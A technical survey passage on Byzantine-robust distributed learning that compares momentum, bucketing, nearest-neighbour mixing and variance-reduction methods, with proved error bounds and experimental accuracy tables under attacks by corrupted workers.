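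Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing, with buckets of size s, divides the expected squared distance between honest messages by s. But one attacker can spoil a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can also grow by a factor of s. With buckets of two, five attackers among 25 workers can spoil five of 13 buckets, or 38%. To keep spoiled buckets from outnumbering clean ones, s can be at most n/(2f). With seven or more attackers among 25 workers, even buckets of two are too large.

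With buckets of two, the proof for Krum holds only when fewer than one in eight workers are Byzantine, a stricter limit than for the other rules. The mimic experiment exceeded that limit, which may be why Krum remained far behind the other rules.

The main reason to combine bucketing with momentum is that bucketing increases the Byzantine share. Bucketing could reduce noise by itself, but matching momentum's 19-fold reduction at β = 0.9 would take buckets of 19, and 25 workers would fill only two. Momentum reduces the noise without increasing the Byzantine share, so small buckets can be used to reduce the offsets. With σ² = 16 and ζ² = 1, buckets of two lower the spread to about 8.5 without momentum, 0.92 at β = 0.9 and 0.54 at β = 0.99. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments with sorted data, momentum alone was not enough against *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation, and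 adding bucketing helped.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the random groups. In an unlucky round, similar messages may land in the same buckets and leave the spread as large as before. Attackers can do the most damage in such rounds.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, including the message itself.

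In the mimic example, n − f is 20. The 20 messages nearest to a +1 are 15 at +1 (including itself) and five at −1, so it becomes their average, 0.5. The 20 nearest to a −1 are ten of each, so it becomes 0. The median is then 0.5 instead of 1, which cuts the squared error to a quarter, although bucketing usually does better here. When the attackers send extreme values, mixing removes the error entirely. If they send one million, the 20 messages nearest to any honest one are the honest messages, so all 20 become the honest average and the median returns it.

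Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes an aggregator's coefficient κ to at most

κ' = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With one attacker among 25 workers, the guaranteed coefficient for the coordinate-wise median falls from 4.4 to 1.8. As more honest workers join, κ' goes to zero, which the median alone cannot achieve. But with five attackers, the factor 8f/(n − f) is 2, and the guarantee weakens as the coefficient rises from 7.1 to 16.2. The proof ensures a smaller spread only if fewer than one in nine workers are Byzantine.

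In practice, mixing helps well beyond that limit. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST data divided very unevenly among 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and used worker momentum with β = 0.9 throughout. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks: *A Little Is Enough*, inner-product manipulation, flipped labels, reversed gradients and mimic. Without attackers, training reached 98.0% accuracy.

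| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The first column is strong evidence that momentum with an ordinary robust rule is not enough when data differ. With bucketing, the median and trimmed mean give the same result because trimming four of nine buckets from each end leaves only the middle one. These figures somewhat overstate performance because they use the highest accuracy each run reached at any point. Mixing was not best against every attack. Against *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone but only 81.3% with mixing.

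### How close the proved bounds come to the floor

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved the first matching upper bound for worker momentum. It has a lasting term of order cδζ², plus terms that vanish as T grows. In Allouah and colleagues' theorem, the lasting term is 36κζ², which has the same order as the lower bound when κ is proportional to f/n.

The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant factor. For the trimmed mean with 25 workers and five attackers, the upper bound of 36κζ² is 96ζ², whereas the proved lower bound is ζ²/12. With exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues reduce the upper bound to 4κζ², or about 11ζ². This bound does not depend on chance, because the server returns the parameters from the round whose aggregated gradient has the smallest norm.

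The double-momentum method of Li and colleagues also has a floor of order κζ², the same as its single-momentum predecessor. This is expected, because averaging a second time does not change a steady offset either.

Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, obtain a different error floor under a stronger assumption about the data. They require every honest worker's gradient to lie within ζ_max of the average, instead of limiting only the mean squared difference. In their method, Momentum Screening, workers send momentum, and the server averages only those messages that have at least half of all messages within a chosen radius. The error floor is of order δ²ζ_max², and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order under this assumption.

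This does not contradict the bound of order δζ². The hard case for that bound has a few honest workers with very unusual data, which makes ζ_max much larger than ζ when δ is small. Ignoring constants, the new floor is lower when ζ_max/ζ is below 1/√δ. With 25 workers, that limit is about 2.2 for five attackers and 5 for one. Murata and colleagues measured ratios of roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks, so screening should have the lower floor when attackers are rare, but not always when they make up a fifth of the workers.

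The server can screen workers without knowing f, but the screening radius has to cover ζ_max and the noise left after momentum. If the radius is too small, the server will exclude honest workers with unusual data. The proof also requires large noise values to be as rare as under a normal distribution.

### Accuracy as data become more alike

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* varies how evenly the CIFAR-10 classes are divided among honest workers, using a setting called the Dirichlet concentration. At 0.1, each worker has a very uneven mix of classes, and at 10 the mixes are fairly similar. Eight of the 25 workers (nominally 30%) are Byzantine and use inner-product manipulation.

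| Dirichlet concentration | Muon's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 86.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% |

The pattern fits a floor that rises with heterogeneity. Uneven data alone cannot explain most of the accuracy lost at 0.1, because Muon reached 88.0% there without attackers. But the sweep records accuracy after 500 rounds, so it does not measure the floor in the theorems, which is the gradient that would remain after very long training. The server also used buckets of two. With eight attackers, an average of about seven of the 13 buckets contain a Byzantine message, so the aggregator's worst-case guarantee doesn't apply even when the workers' data are nearly alike.

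### Ways to avoid the floor

The lower bound assumes that honest workers may still disagree at the best shared parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the floor disappears if their disagreement shrinks along with the gradient:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ B² · ‖∇F(x)‖²

At a point where ∇F is zero, every honest worker's gradient must then be zero too. This is plausible for a network large enough to fit all the workers' data at once, and in the paper's experiments B² fell as the network grew. But the theorem requires B² < 1/(60cδ). For the trimmed mean with five attackers among 25 workers, B must be below about 0.11, so the honest gradients can typically differ from their average by only about 11% of its length.

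In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the workers train only the earlier layers together, and each worker keeps a personal output layer. In every round, a worker fits its output layer to its own data, then computes a gradient for the shared layers. It sends the momentum of these gradients to a robust aggregator.

The personal layers account for differences between workers that would otherwise appear as offsets. In the example with minima at 0 and 4, no shared x can minimize the loss for both groups. If x belonged to the personal layer, each worker could keep its own value, which the attackers could not influence.

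The resulting error bound has no lasting ζ² term. It does keep a sampling error, which up to constants and logarithms is

κ · (d_shared/(N(n − f)) + d_personal/N) · (variance of the label noise)

Here N is the number of examples per worker, and d_shared and d_personal are the sizes of the shared and personal parts. More rounds do not reduce this error, but ten times as much data per worker divides it by ten. The personal term does not shrink as more workers join, because each worker fits its output layer by itself.

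Toso and colleagues assume that one set of shared layers can fit every honest worker's data and that each worker fits its output layer exactly in every round. If no such shared layers exist, the honest gradients will presumably keep some offsets, which attackers can again exploit.

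## When does the memory in momentum stop helping?

Differences between workers' data limit how much disagreement momentum can remove, but an honest worker's running average still accurately reflects its own gradients. Averaging over past gradients becomes a weakness if workers switch between honest and Byzantine behavior during training, if many of them miss rounds, or if attackers exploit how slowly the averaged messages change.

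### Attackers that change places

When an attacker releases a worker, the worker's running average still contains the bad gradients. After k honest rounds, their weight is β^k times what it was at release. The table shows roughly how many rounds this weight takes to fall.

| Remaining share | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 10% | 22 | 229 | 2,301 |
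| 1% | 44 | 458 | 4,603 |

Larger errors take longer to fade from the momentum average. With β = 0.99, if a faulty chip produces a single gradient 1,000 times too long, it enters the average at ten times the length of a normal message. It then takes about 229 more rounds to shrink to normal length.

The proofs still hold when workers fail only now and then, as long as fewer than half of the workers ever turn Byzantine. A Byzantine worker may send anything, including correct gradients, so a machine that fails occasionally counts as Byzantine for the whole run.

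Momentum's memory becomes a problem when the set of Byzantine workers changes during training, because workers that have recovered still send averages containing their old corrupted gradients. Suppose 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, a different five take their place every 50 rounds, and β = 0.99. In round 101, five workers are Byzantine, five have just recovered, and five recovered 50 rounds ago but still keep 60% of their corrupted averages. Corrupted messages therefore outnumber clean ones by 15 to 10, although no round had more than five Byzantine workers.

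*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) turns this into a general attack. In its example, one of three workers is Byzantine at a time, and the role passes to the next worker every 1/(3α) rounds, or about every 33 rounds at β = 0.99. While a worker is Byzantine, it builds up and maintains an offset v in its momentum. The offset decays only to about half of v during the worker's 67 honest rounds before its next turn. After the first cycle, every message contains at least 48% of v.

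Since v can have any length, no aggregator can limit the damage. Averaged over a cycle, the median of the three offsets is about 0.85v and their mean is about 0.82v, so the median gives no protection.

Without momentum, the same rotation would do far less harm, because only one of the three gradients would be wrong in any round and the median would stay within the range of the other two. Momentum can therefore be worse than no momentum when attackers rotate. In a simulation with a simple quadratic loss and β between 0.9 and 0.995, Dorfman and colleagues found that the final error grew with the size of v under rotating attackers, but not under a fixed attacker.

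The attack needs few changes of identity. The convergence theorems make α proportional to 1/√T. If α = 1/√T, the attackers change identities about 3√T times in T rounds, or about 300 times in 10,000 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues suggested registering participants in advance, but that does not stop an attacker who takes over registered workers.

### Averaging within a round

DynaBRO, the alternative that Dorfman and colleagues propose, does its averaging within each round. A worker can reduce its noise without relying on the past by computing many gradients at the same parameters. For the bias to become small enough, each worker would need on the order of T gradients per round. DynaBRO achieves nearly the same result on average, at a much lower cost, by choosing the number of gradients at random:

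1. The server draws a level J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.
2. Each honest worker computes 2^J gradients at the current parameters.
3. The server applies a robust aggregator to one gradient per worker, to averages of 2^(J−1) gradients, and to averages of 2^J gradients. Call the results a_0, a_(J−1) and a_J.
4. The server's gradient estimate is a_0 + 2^J · (a_J − a_(J−1)), or just a_0 if 2^J is larger than T.

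Level j has probability 2^(−j), which cancels the multiplier 2^j. When we add up the expected differences over all levels, only the output at the highest level remains, where each worker averages at least T/2 gradients. For T = 10,000, the paper's formula gives an average of about 20 gradients per worker per round. The number varies widely between rounds, and roughly one round in 550 requires 1,024 gradients or more from every worker.

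If a worker changes sides partway through a round, its averages mix honest and corrupted gradients, and the multiplier 2^J magnifies the error. DynaBRO therefore drops the correction when a_J and a_(J−1) are further apart than honest noise can explain. To set this limit, the server needs a bound V on the error of every honest gradient. Up to logarithmic factors, Dorfman and colleagues prove that the average of E‖∇F‖² is at most of order

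V · √(LΦγ/T) + V²γ · S/T

Here γ = 2κ + 1/n, Φ is the initial excess loss, and S is the number of rounds in which some worker switches between honest and Byzantine partway through the round. The first term is the usual rate, and the second doesn't slow convergence if S is at most of order √T. If S grows faster than √T but slower than T, training still converges, but more slowly.

Changes between rounds do not count towards S, so attackers may take over different workers in every round. This is consistent with Karimireddy and colleagues' result that convergence is impossible if identities may change freely every round, because that result applies when each worker computes one gradient per round. DynaBRO's workers compute at least two and must stay either honest or Byzantine for all of them. If attackers could switch workers after every gradient, S would equal T and the second term would become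 a permanent error floor. DynaBRO needs honest workers to stay honest for only one round, while momentum needs them to stay honest for a multiple of 1/(1 − β) rounds.

In an experiment on MNIST, eight of 17 workers reversed their gradients, and a new random set of attackers was chosen every K rounds. With trimmed-mean aggregation, momentum with β = 0.99 failed even at K = 100, while β = 0.9 worked well at K = 20. This is consistent with the decay formula, since the old average keeps 37% of its weight after 100 rounds at β = 0.99 but only 12% after 20 rounds at β = 0.9. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable down to K = 5, with the same total number of gradients and without the filter.

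Momentum worked better when faults were rare. On CIFAR-10, workers turned Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. In the mildest setting, where the chosen rates imply that about 9% of workers were Byzantine at a time, momentum with β = 0.9 slightly outperformed DynaBRO. DynaBRO did much better in two harsher settings, where the share was about a third and some rounds had a Byzantine majority. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether a filter like theirs could also protect worker momentum.

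### Clients that miss rounds

In federated learning, the server usually receives messages from only some of the clients in each round, so Byzantine clients can be a majority in a round even if they are a small minority overall. Suppose two of ten clients are Byzantine and each client takes part with probability p = 0.1. The Byzantine clients then outnumber the honest ones in about one round in twelve. No aggregator that uses only the messages from such a round is reliable, even if the clients use momentum.

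*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) solves this by storing every client's latest momentum on the server. In each round, its method, DeMoA, applies the robust aggregator to all n stored vectors, including those of absent clients. In the example, two of the ten vectors are always Byzantine.

Stored momentum goes out of date, so DeMoA gradually shrinks it:

- If the client takes part, m_t = (1 − αp) · m_(t-1) + α · g_t.
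- If the client is absent, m_t = (1 − αp) · m_(t-1).

On average, a new gradient receives weight αp, as in ordinary momentum with β = 1 − αp. A simpler rule would leave absent clients' momentum unchanged and apply ordinary momentum to the others. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the simpler rule is noisier, but their calculation omits an inner product. With exact gradients, the variance that random participation adds in one round is

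- α²p(1 − p) · ‖g_t‖² for DeMoA
- α²p(1 − p) · ‖g_t − m_(t-1)‖² for the simpler rule

The simpler rule is therefore less noisy when the gradient changes slowly, because the stored momentum is then close to the new gradient. DeMoA's convergence proof does not depend on this comparison.

Missing rounds also make the trade-off between noise and lag worse. For a constant gradient g, the variance of an honest client's stored momentum under DeMoA settles at

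α/(2 − αp) · (σ² + (1 − p) · ‖g‖²)

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, this divides the gradient noise by about 20, much as β = 0.9 does when every client takes part. But the old average loses only 1% of its weight per round, so it lags as much as it would with β = 0.99.

Otsuka and colleagues prove that the error floor is of order cδζ², the same as with full participation. The main noise terms shrink as 1/√(pT), so p = 0.1 requires about ten times as many rounds as full participation but roughly the same number of messages. Their rule sets αp to about 9.5Lη, close to the 8Lη that Karimireddy and colleagues use for full participation.

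The guarantee has strict conditions. All clients must take part in the first round, and afterwards each must take part independently at random, which excludes phones that are available only at night. If the differences in data do not grow with the gradient, the Byzantine fraction must satisfy

δ < 1/(60cα(1 − p))

The paper considers this mild and gives an example with c = 10 and α = 1. With these values and p = 0.1, fewer than one client in 540 can be Byzantine. Long runs use a smaller α, and 20% of clients can be Byzantine once α is below about 0.009.

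In the main experiment, ten clients, two of them Byzantine, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1 and centered clipping. DeMoA was the most accurate method in most tests, while plain SGD and ordinary worker momentum collapsed in the first epoch. The setup was very hard for the other methods because on average only one client took part per round, and in about a third of rounds nobody did. In a milder test on MNIST with p = 0.5, the curves for SGD and ordinary momentum stop at the first round with a Byzantine majority, so they don't show whether these methods would have recovered in later rounds. DeMoA did badly with some other aggregators.

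DeMoA also beat ordinary momentum when there were no attackers, so keeping information about absent clients seems useful for more than defense. But the server must store one vector per client, which takes about 440 gigabytes for 10,000 clients and a model the size of ResNet-18.

### Workers that run at different speeds

In asynchronous training, the server updates the parameters whenever any worker finishes a gradient, so fast workers have more influence. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine and work six times as fast as the others, they send 60% of all updates. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) therefore requires the Byzantine share of updates to stay below one half throughout training.

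Their aggregators also weight each worker by the number of updates it has sent, because a worker that has sent more updates has averaged over more data. For example, if three workers send the values 1, 2 and 9 and have weights 5, 1 and 1, the weighted median is 1, while the ordinary median is 2.

Delays make gradients out of date and can hide the effect of an attack. Dahan and Levy nevertheless prove that the excess loss goes to zero at the best possible rate, which no earlier method had achieved with Byzantine workers and asynchronous updates. The result holds for convex losses and identical data when each worker's longest delay is at most a fixed multiple of its shortest. Their method uses double momentum, a variance-reduction technique that can draw on the entire history of gradients. This long memory probably makes it even more vulnerable to workers that switch between honest and Byzantine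 behavior.

### Attacks aimed at the previous output

Centered clipping adds a memory at the server, because it normally measures each message's distance from the previous round's output. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, point out that attackers can work out that output, because the server sends everyone the new parameters each round and the difference between two successive versions is η times the output.

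In earlier attacks, Byzantine workers sent messages near the current honest average, so clipping pulled the messages back towards the previous output. In the new attack, they send messages close to the previous output, where clipping has little effect, and push at right angles to it. Because the output changes slowly, these pushes point in similar directions from round to round and add up.

Momentum makes it easier for an attacker to keep a steady direction. In Özfatura and colleagues' runs of *A Little Is Enough*, the cosine similarity between successive shifts (1 for identical directions) was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 at β = 0.99. When they reversed the shift in every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally, which confirms that the attack depends on its shifts adding up.

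The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data and five attackers among 25 workers. The setup closely follows the one in which Karimireddy and colleagues found centered clipping to be the best rule.

| Rule | New attack, no momentum | New attack, β = 0.9 | New attack, β = 0.99 | *A Little Is Enough*, β = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% | 80.1% |
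| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 84.6% |
| Geometric median | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 72.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 82.9% |

The predictable centre accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. The geometric median and the trimmed mean do not use the previous output, yet at β = 0.99 the new attack leaves them 17 to 20 points less accurate than the older one. The gap is 36 points for centered clipping with τ = 1, so the centre probably adds to the damage. In separate tests, attacks close to the previous output did more harm to centered clipping, while the geometric median suffered more from attacks close to the current honest average.

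Momentum still helps overall, since accuracy under the new attack rises with β in every row. With one attacker, centered clipping with τ = 1 reached 60.4% without momentum and 85.4% at β = 0.9. The benefit was less consistent when workers had different data. With three attackers, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the accuracy of the same rule from 43.8% to 37.0%.

Accuracy also depends on the clipping radius. At β = 0.99, honest messages are close together, so a radius of 1 may give attackers more influence than necessary. Reducing the radius to 0.1 raised accuracy from 48.9% to 64.8%. But when workers had different data, training with momentum and the smaller radius failed to converge even without attackers. These results seriously qualify Karimireddy and colleagues' finding, from tests without momentum, that the radius hardly affects accuracy.

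These results show that a defence can perform well against the two standard time-coupled attacks and still fail against a new one. They don't contradict the convergence theorems, which allow attackers to send any message. The guarantee for centered clipping covers at most two attackers among 25, and these tests had five.

To fix this, Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centered clipping. The server divides the workers into small groups, each containing some messages that agree closely with the previous output and some that agree less. It clips the first group's average, uses the result as the centre for the next group, and repeats this for the remaining groups. Attackers cannot easily predict the later centres. On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, the method was nearly as accurate as training without attackers.

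The repair still uses the predictable centre for the first group. As printed, the algorithm outputs the last group's average whenever that average lies within the clipping radius, so one group of three workers could determine the whole step. Özfatura and colleagues tested the method against their own attack and four older ones, but not against an attack designed to defeat it.

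## How does momentum compare with other ways to reduce variance?

Momentum reduces noise by reusing old gradients. This requires no extra computation, but it makes the estimate lag behind the current gradient and prolongs the effect of a worker's past errors. The alternatives either compute more gradients in each round or correct the old ones for how far the parameters have moved since they were computed.

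### Larger mini-batches

A mini-batch b times as large divides the variance by b, so matching momentum's variance reduction takes 19 times as many examples at β = 0.9 and 199 times as many at β = 0.99. Larger batches have no lag, because every gradient comes from the current parameters. The full reduction applies from the first round, and a worker that recovers from a fault sends correct messages at once. Lag also makes momentum less useful than the factors of 19 and 199 suggest. In the earlier example where noise and lag together caused an error of at least 0.6, a batch 44 times as large would do equally well without momentum.

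The two reductions multiply, so workers can use both. But if the total number of gradients is fixed, a batch twice as large leaves half as many rounds. Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied this trade-off for identical data by replacing σ² with σ²/b in the 2021 theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues. The main noise term then depends only on b · T, so the larger batch and the smaller number of rounds cancel exactly. Two effects remain: fewer rounds increase the terms proportional to 1/T, and a larger batch reduces the extra noise that comes from starting each momentum at a single gradient. If the honest workers compute C gradients in total, the bound is lowest at

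b* = [ 3cδ(1 + cδn) · σ⁴ · C / (16 · (LΦn)² · (1 − δ)) ]^(1/3)

where σ² is now the variance for one training example. This batch size grows with the Byzantine fraction. For the trimmed mean with 25 workers, σ = 4, L = 1, Φ = 10 and C = 200,000, it is about 5 with one attacker and 21 with five.

However, the argument depends entirely on the start of training. Momentum that starts from zero largely avoids the start-up noise, so the formula gives little guidance for it. Yang and colleagues also derive a formula for steps of fixed length, which gives a best batch size below one with the same numbers and five attackers.

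Their experiments support large batches more strongly. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers, β = 0.9 and the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Each run made 160 passes through the data, whatever the batch size, and they chose the learning rate separately for each setting. The table shows which batch size per worker, from 32 to 1,024, gave the highest accuracy.

| Rule | Best batch, no attackers | Best batch, 1 attacker | Best batch, 3 attackers | Accuracy with 3 attackers, batch of 32 | Accuracy with 3 attackers, best batch |
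| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 38.6% | 83.5% |
| Geometric median | 32 | 128 | 256 | 63.1% | 87.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 32 | 128 | 512 | 33.1% | 83.3% |
| Centered clipping | 32 | 128 | 512 | 72.8% | 87.5% |

Without attackers, increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 images lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, so large batches are a poor default when attacks are unlikely. But they save time because the machines communicate less often and use their graphics cards more efficiently. With centered clipping and no attack, a run took 2,007 seconds with batches of 32 and 315 seconds with batches of 512.

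These runs show that β = 0.9 is not enough against three attackers among eight when batches are small, but they don't show that larger batches are better than more momentum, because the comparison kept β at 0.9. Raising β to 0.99 would cut the variance about tenfold, not far from the 16-fold cut from increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images. The benefit of larger batches also depends on the attack. Under inner-product manipulation with three attackers, the same increase in batch size raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.4% to 84.1% but lowered the coordinate-wise median's from 84.0% to 79.2%. Krum stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing, at both batch sizes.

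### Correcting old gradients

To correct for lag, a worker can estimate how much the gradient has changed since the last round by evaluating the same mini-batch at both the new and the previous parameters. Let g_t(x) be the gradient at x on the mini-batch drawn in round t. The corrected momentum is

m_t = g_t(x_(t-1)) + β · (m_(t-1) − g_t(x_(t-2)))

This is ordinary momentum plus β · (g_t(x_(t-1)) − g_t(x_(t-2))). The method goes by the names MVR (momentum-based variance reduction) and STORM.

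Suppose the true gradient at x is x, but noise makes this round's mini-batch gradient x − 2. The parameter has just moved from 5 to 4, and the old momentum was 5, the true gradient at the old point. With β = 0.9, ordinary momentum becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, although the true gradient is now 4. The error of 0.7 is 0.9 from lag plus −0.2 from noise. Corrected momentum uses the mini-batch gradients at both points, 2 and 3, and becomes 2 + 0.9 × (5 − 3) = 3.8, which leaves only the noise error of −0.2.

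In general, if e_t is the error of the corrected momentum and ε_t(x) is the noise in g_t(x), then

e_t = β · e_(t-1) + (1 − β) · ε_t(x_(t-1)) + β · (ε_t(x_(t-1)) − ε_t(x_(t-2)))

The change in the true gradient has dropped out. The last term replaces it, but this term averages zero and gets fresh noise each round, so it adds up much more slowly than lag does. How large it is depends on a new constant ℓ, which limits how fast the gradient of a single mini-batch can change:

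‖g_t(x) − g_t(y)‖ ≤ ℓ · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

With β = 0.99 and steps of length s, the last term adds a typical error of at most about 7ℓs, while ordinary lag can add up to 99Ls.

With both noise terms included, the expected squared error stays below about ασ² + ℓ²s²/α in the long run. In the example with σ = 4 and Ls = 0.002, ordinary momentum had a total error of 0.6 at best. If ℓ = L, corrected momentum with α = 0.0005 lowers this to 0.13. Corrected momentum requires two gradients per training example, but using the same computation to double the batch size would only lower ordinary momentum's error to about 0.48.

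The advantage depends on ℓ, which can be far larger than L. If one training example in 100 has the loss 50x² and all the others have flat losses, the average loss has L = 1, but ℓ = 100 for mini-batches of one. In the calculation above, ℓ = 10L raises the error of corrected momentum to 0.4, and ℓ = 100L raises it to about 1.3, which is worse than ordinary momentum.

Without lag, a worker can average over a much longer period. Karimireddy and colleagues set α in proportion to L²η² instead of Lη, and prove that the average of E‖∇F‖² is at most of order

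(Lσ · √(cδ + 1/n) / T)^(2/3)

The bound on the squared gradient length thus falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Halving the bound on the gradient length takes 8 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times for ordinary momentum. With the trimmed mean, five attackers among 25 workers multiply the required number of rounds by about 6 instead of 34, ignoring constants.

Dahan and Levy (2024) point out in *Fault Tolerant ML* that corrected momentum is not necessarily unbiased given the current parameters, although *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) and Li and colleagues both describe it that way. The error averages zero over many possible training runs, but the current parameters depend on past noise that is still in the momentum, so the average error for given parameters need not be zero.

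### Averaging the parameters as well

Dahan and Levy combine corrected momentum with a second mechanism that limits how far the parameters move each round. The server updates a sequence w_t in the usual way, but the workers compute their gradients at x_t, a weighted average of w_1 to w_t in which w_k has weight k. The newest point makes up only 2/(t + 1) of this average. If the parameters must stay within a region of diameter D, x_t therefore moves by at most 2D/(t + 1), whatever the attackers send.

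In round t, each worker gives the newest gradient weight 1/t, so β rises towards 1 during training. Multiplying the formula for the error by t gives

t · e_t = (t − 1) · e_(t-1) + ε_t(x_t) + (t − 1) · (ε_t(x_t) − ε_t(x_(t-1)))

(In this method, the round-t gradient is taken at x_t.) The variance of the first noise term is at most σ². In the second, the factor t − 1 grows, but the movement of the parameters shrinks at the same rate. If σ_L limits how fast the noise changes with the parameters, the second term's typical size never exceeds 2Dσ_L. Each round therefore adds at most σ̃² = 2σ² + 8D²σ_L² to the expected squared length of t · e_t, and dividing by t² gives

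E‖e_t‖² ≤ σ̃²/t

This method's noise bound keeps falling throughout training, unlike that of ordinary momentum with a fixed β, but it can start high. With σ = 4, D = 10 and σ_L = 1, σ̃² is 832, or 52 times the variance of a raw gradient. At these values, the bound takes about 10,300 rounds to fall to σ²/199, the variance that ordinary momentum reaches within several hundred rounds at β = 0.99.

The practical advantage of Dahan and Levy's method is that it is easier to tune. Its momentum weights need no tuning, and its learning rate depends only on L and the number of rounds, T, whereas the learning rate in the usual theorems also depends on σ and the quality of the aggregator. Dahan and Levy show that the learning rates that achieve the best possible convergence rate span a factor of order √T, or about 100 for 10,000 rounds, compared with a constant factor for ordinary momentum. Their guarantee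 covers only convex losses, and the squared gradient error still has the usual floor of order κζ² when workers hold different data.

### Occasional full gradients

If each worker has a fixed dataset of N examples, it can remove the mini-batch noise entirely from time to time by computing the gradient on all of them. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, build a method called Byz-VR-MARINA on this idea. Each round proceeds as follows:

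1. With probability p, every worker computes and sends its full gradient.
2. Otherwise, each worker evaluates one mini-batch at the new and the previous parameters and sends only the difference, which it may compress. The server adds each difference to its own previous gradient estimate.
3. The server applies a robust aggregator to the results.

All the differences are added to the same estimate, so honest workers with identical data disagree only because of noise in the differences, and this noise shrinks as the steps get shorter. The attackers' errors can build up in the server's estimate, but only until the workers next compute full gradients. Honest workers with identical data then all send the same vector, and any rule with a finite κ returns it exactly.

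With 2,000 examples per worker and mini-batches of 32, Gorbunov's method can use full gradients in a round with probability p = 32/2,000 = 0.016. Each worker then computes 2,000 gradients in about one round in 62 and 64 in each of the others. The average is about 95 per round, about three times the 32 needed for ordinary momentum.

For non-convex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues prove

E‖∇F(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ/(ηT) + 24cδζ²/p

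with a learning rate that doesn't depend on T. For identical data, the bound falls as 1/T, faster than with either kind of momentum, and the proof doesn't require a limit on the gradient noise. It does require a limit on how much the noise in the differences grows with the distance between the two points. When workers hold different data, dividing by p makes the floor much higher. In the example with five attackers among 25 workers and the trimmed mean, it is about 1,900ζ², compared with 96ζ² in the theorem for ordinary momentum by Allouah and colleagues.

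Older methods based on the SAGA algorithm avoid computing full gradients by storing information about every training example, so their memory use grows with the dataset. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that SAGA's analysis depends on an unbiased gradient estimate, which robust aggregators don't provide. As a result, the guarantee for the Byzantine-resilient version is much worse than SAGA's own, even without attackers.

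The experimental results for Byz-VR-MARINA are mixed. On a small logistic regression problem with four honest workers and one attacker, each holding the full dataset, its error fell exponentially under every attack tested, which no competing method achieved. It did less well on neural networks. Yang and colleagues report that worker momentum with steps of fixed length clearly outperformed it on identically distributed data, and it also did badly in several of the double-momentum tests described below.

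### Averaging twice

The double-momentum method of Li and colleagues, Byz-DM21, takes a running average of a running average:

v_t = β · v_(t-1) + α · g_t

u_t = β · u_(t-1) + α · v_t

The server and each worker both keep an estimate h of that worker's momentum u_t. The worker sends a compressed version of the difference u_t − h, usually only its largest entries, and both add it to h. The server aggregates these estimates. Anything the worker leaves out remains part of the difference, so the worker can send it later.

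The weights on past gradients show why the second average roughly halves the variance but doubles the delay, as noted earlier. Written out in full, u_t gives a gradient that is r rounds old the weight α²(r + 1)β^r. Squaring these weights and adding them up gives a long-run variance of

σ² · α(2 − 2α + α²)/(2 − α)³

When α is small, this is about ασ²/4, half of the ασ²/2 left by a single average.

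The mean age of a gradient in u_t is 2β/α rounds, twice that in a single average with the same α, because each gradient passes through two averages. A single average with half the α has a variance of σ² · α/(4 − α), which is also about ασ²/4, and a mean age of (2 − α)/α rounds, one round more than with double momentum.

| | Variance reduction | Mean age in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single average, α = 0.1 | 19-fold | 9 |
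| Double average, α = 0.1 | 38-fold | 18 |
| Single average, α = 0.05 | 39-fold | 19 |
| Single average, α = 0.01 | 199-fold | 99 |
| Double average, α = 0.01 | 398-fold | 198 |
| Single average, α = 0.005 | 399-fold | 199 |

Double momentum with α = 0.1 gives less weight to very old gradients than a single average with α = 0.05. Gradients at least 100 rounds old have 0.03% of the weight with double momentum, compared with 0.6% with the single average. This could help after a fault, but it doesn't improve the basic trade-off between noise and lag.

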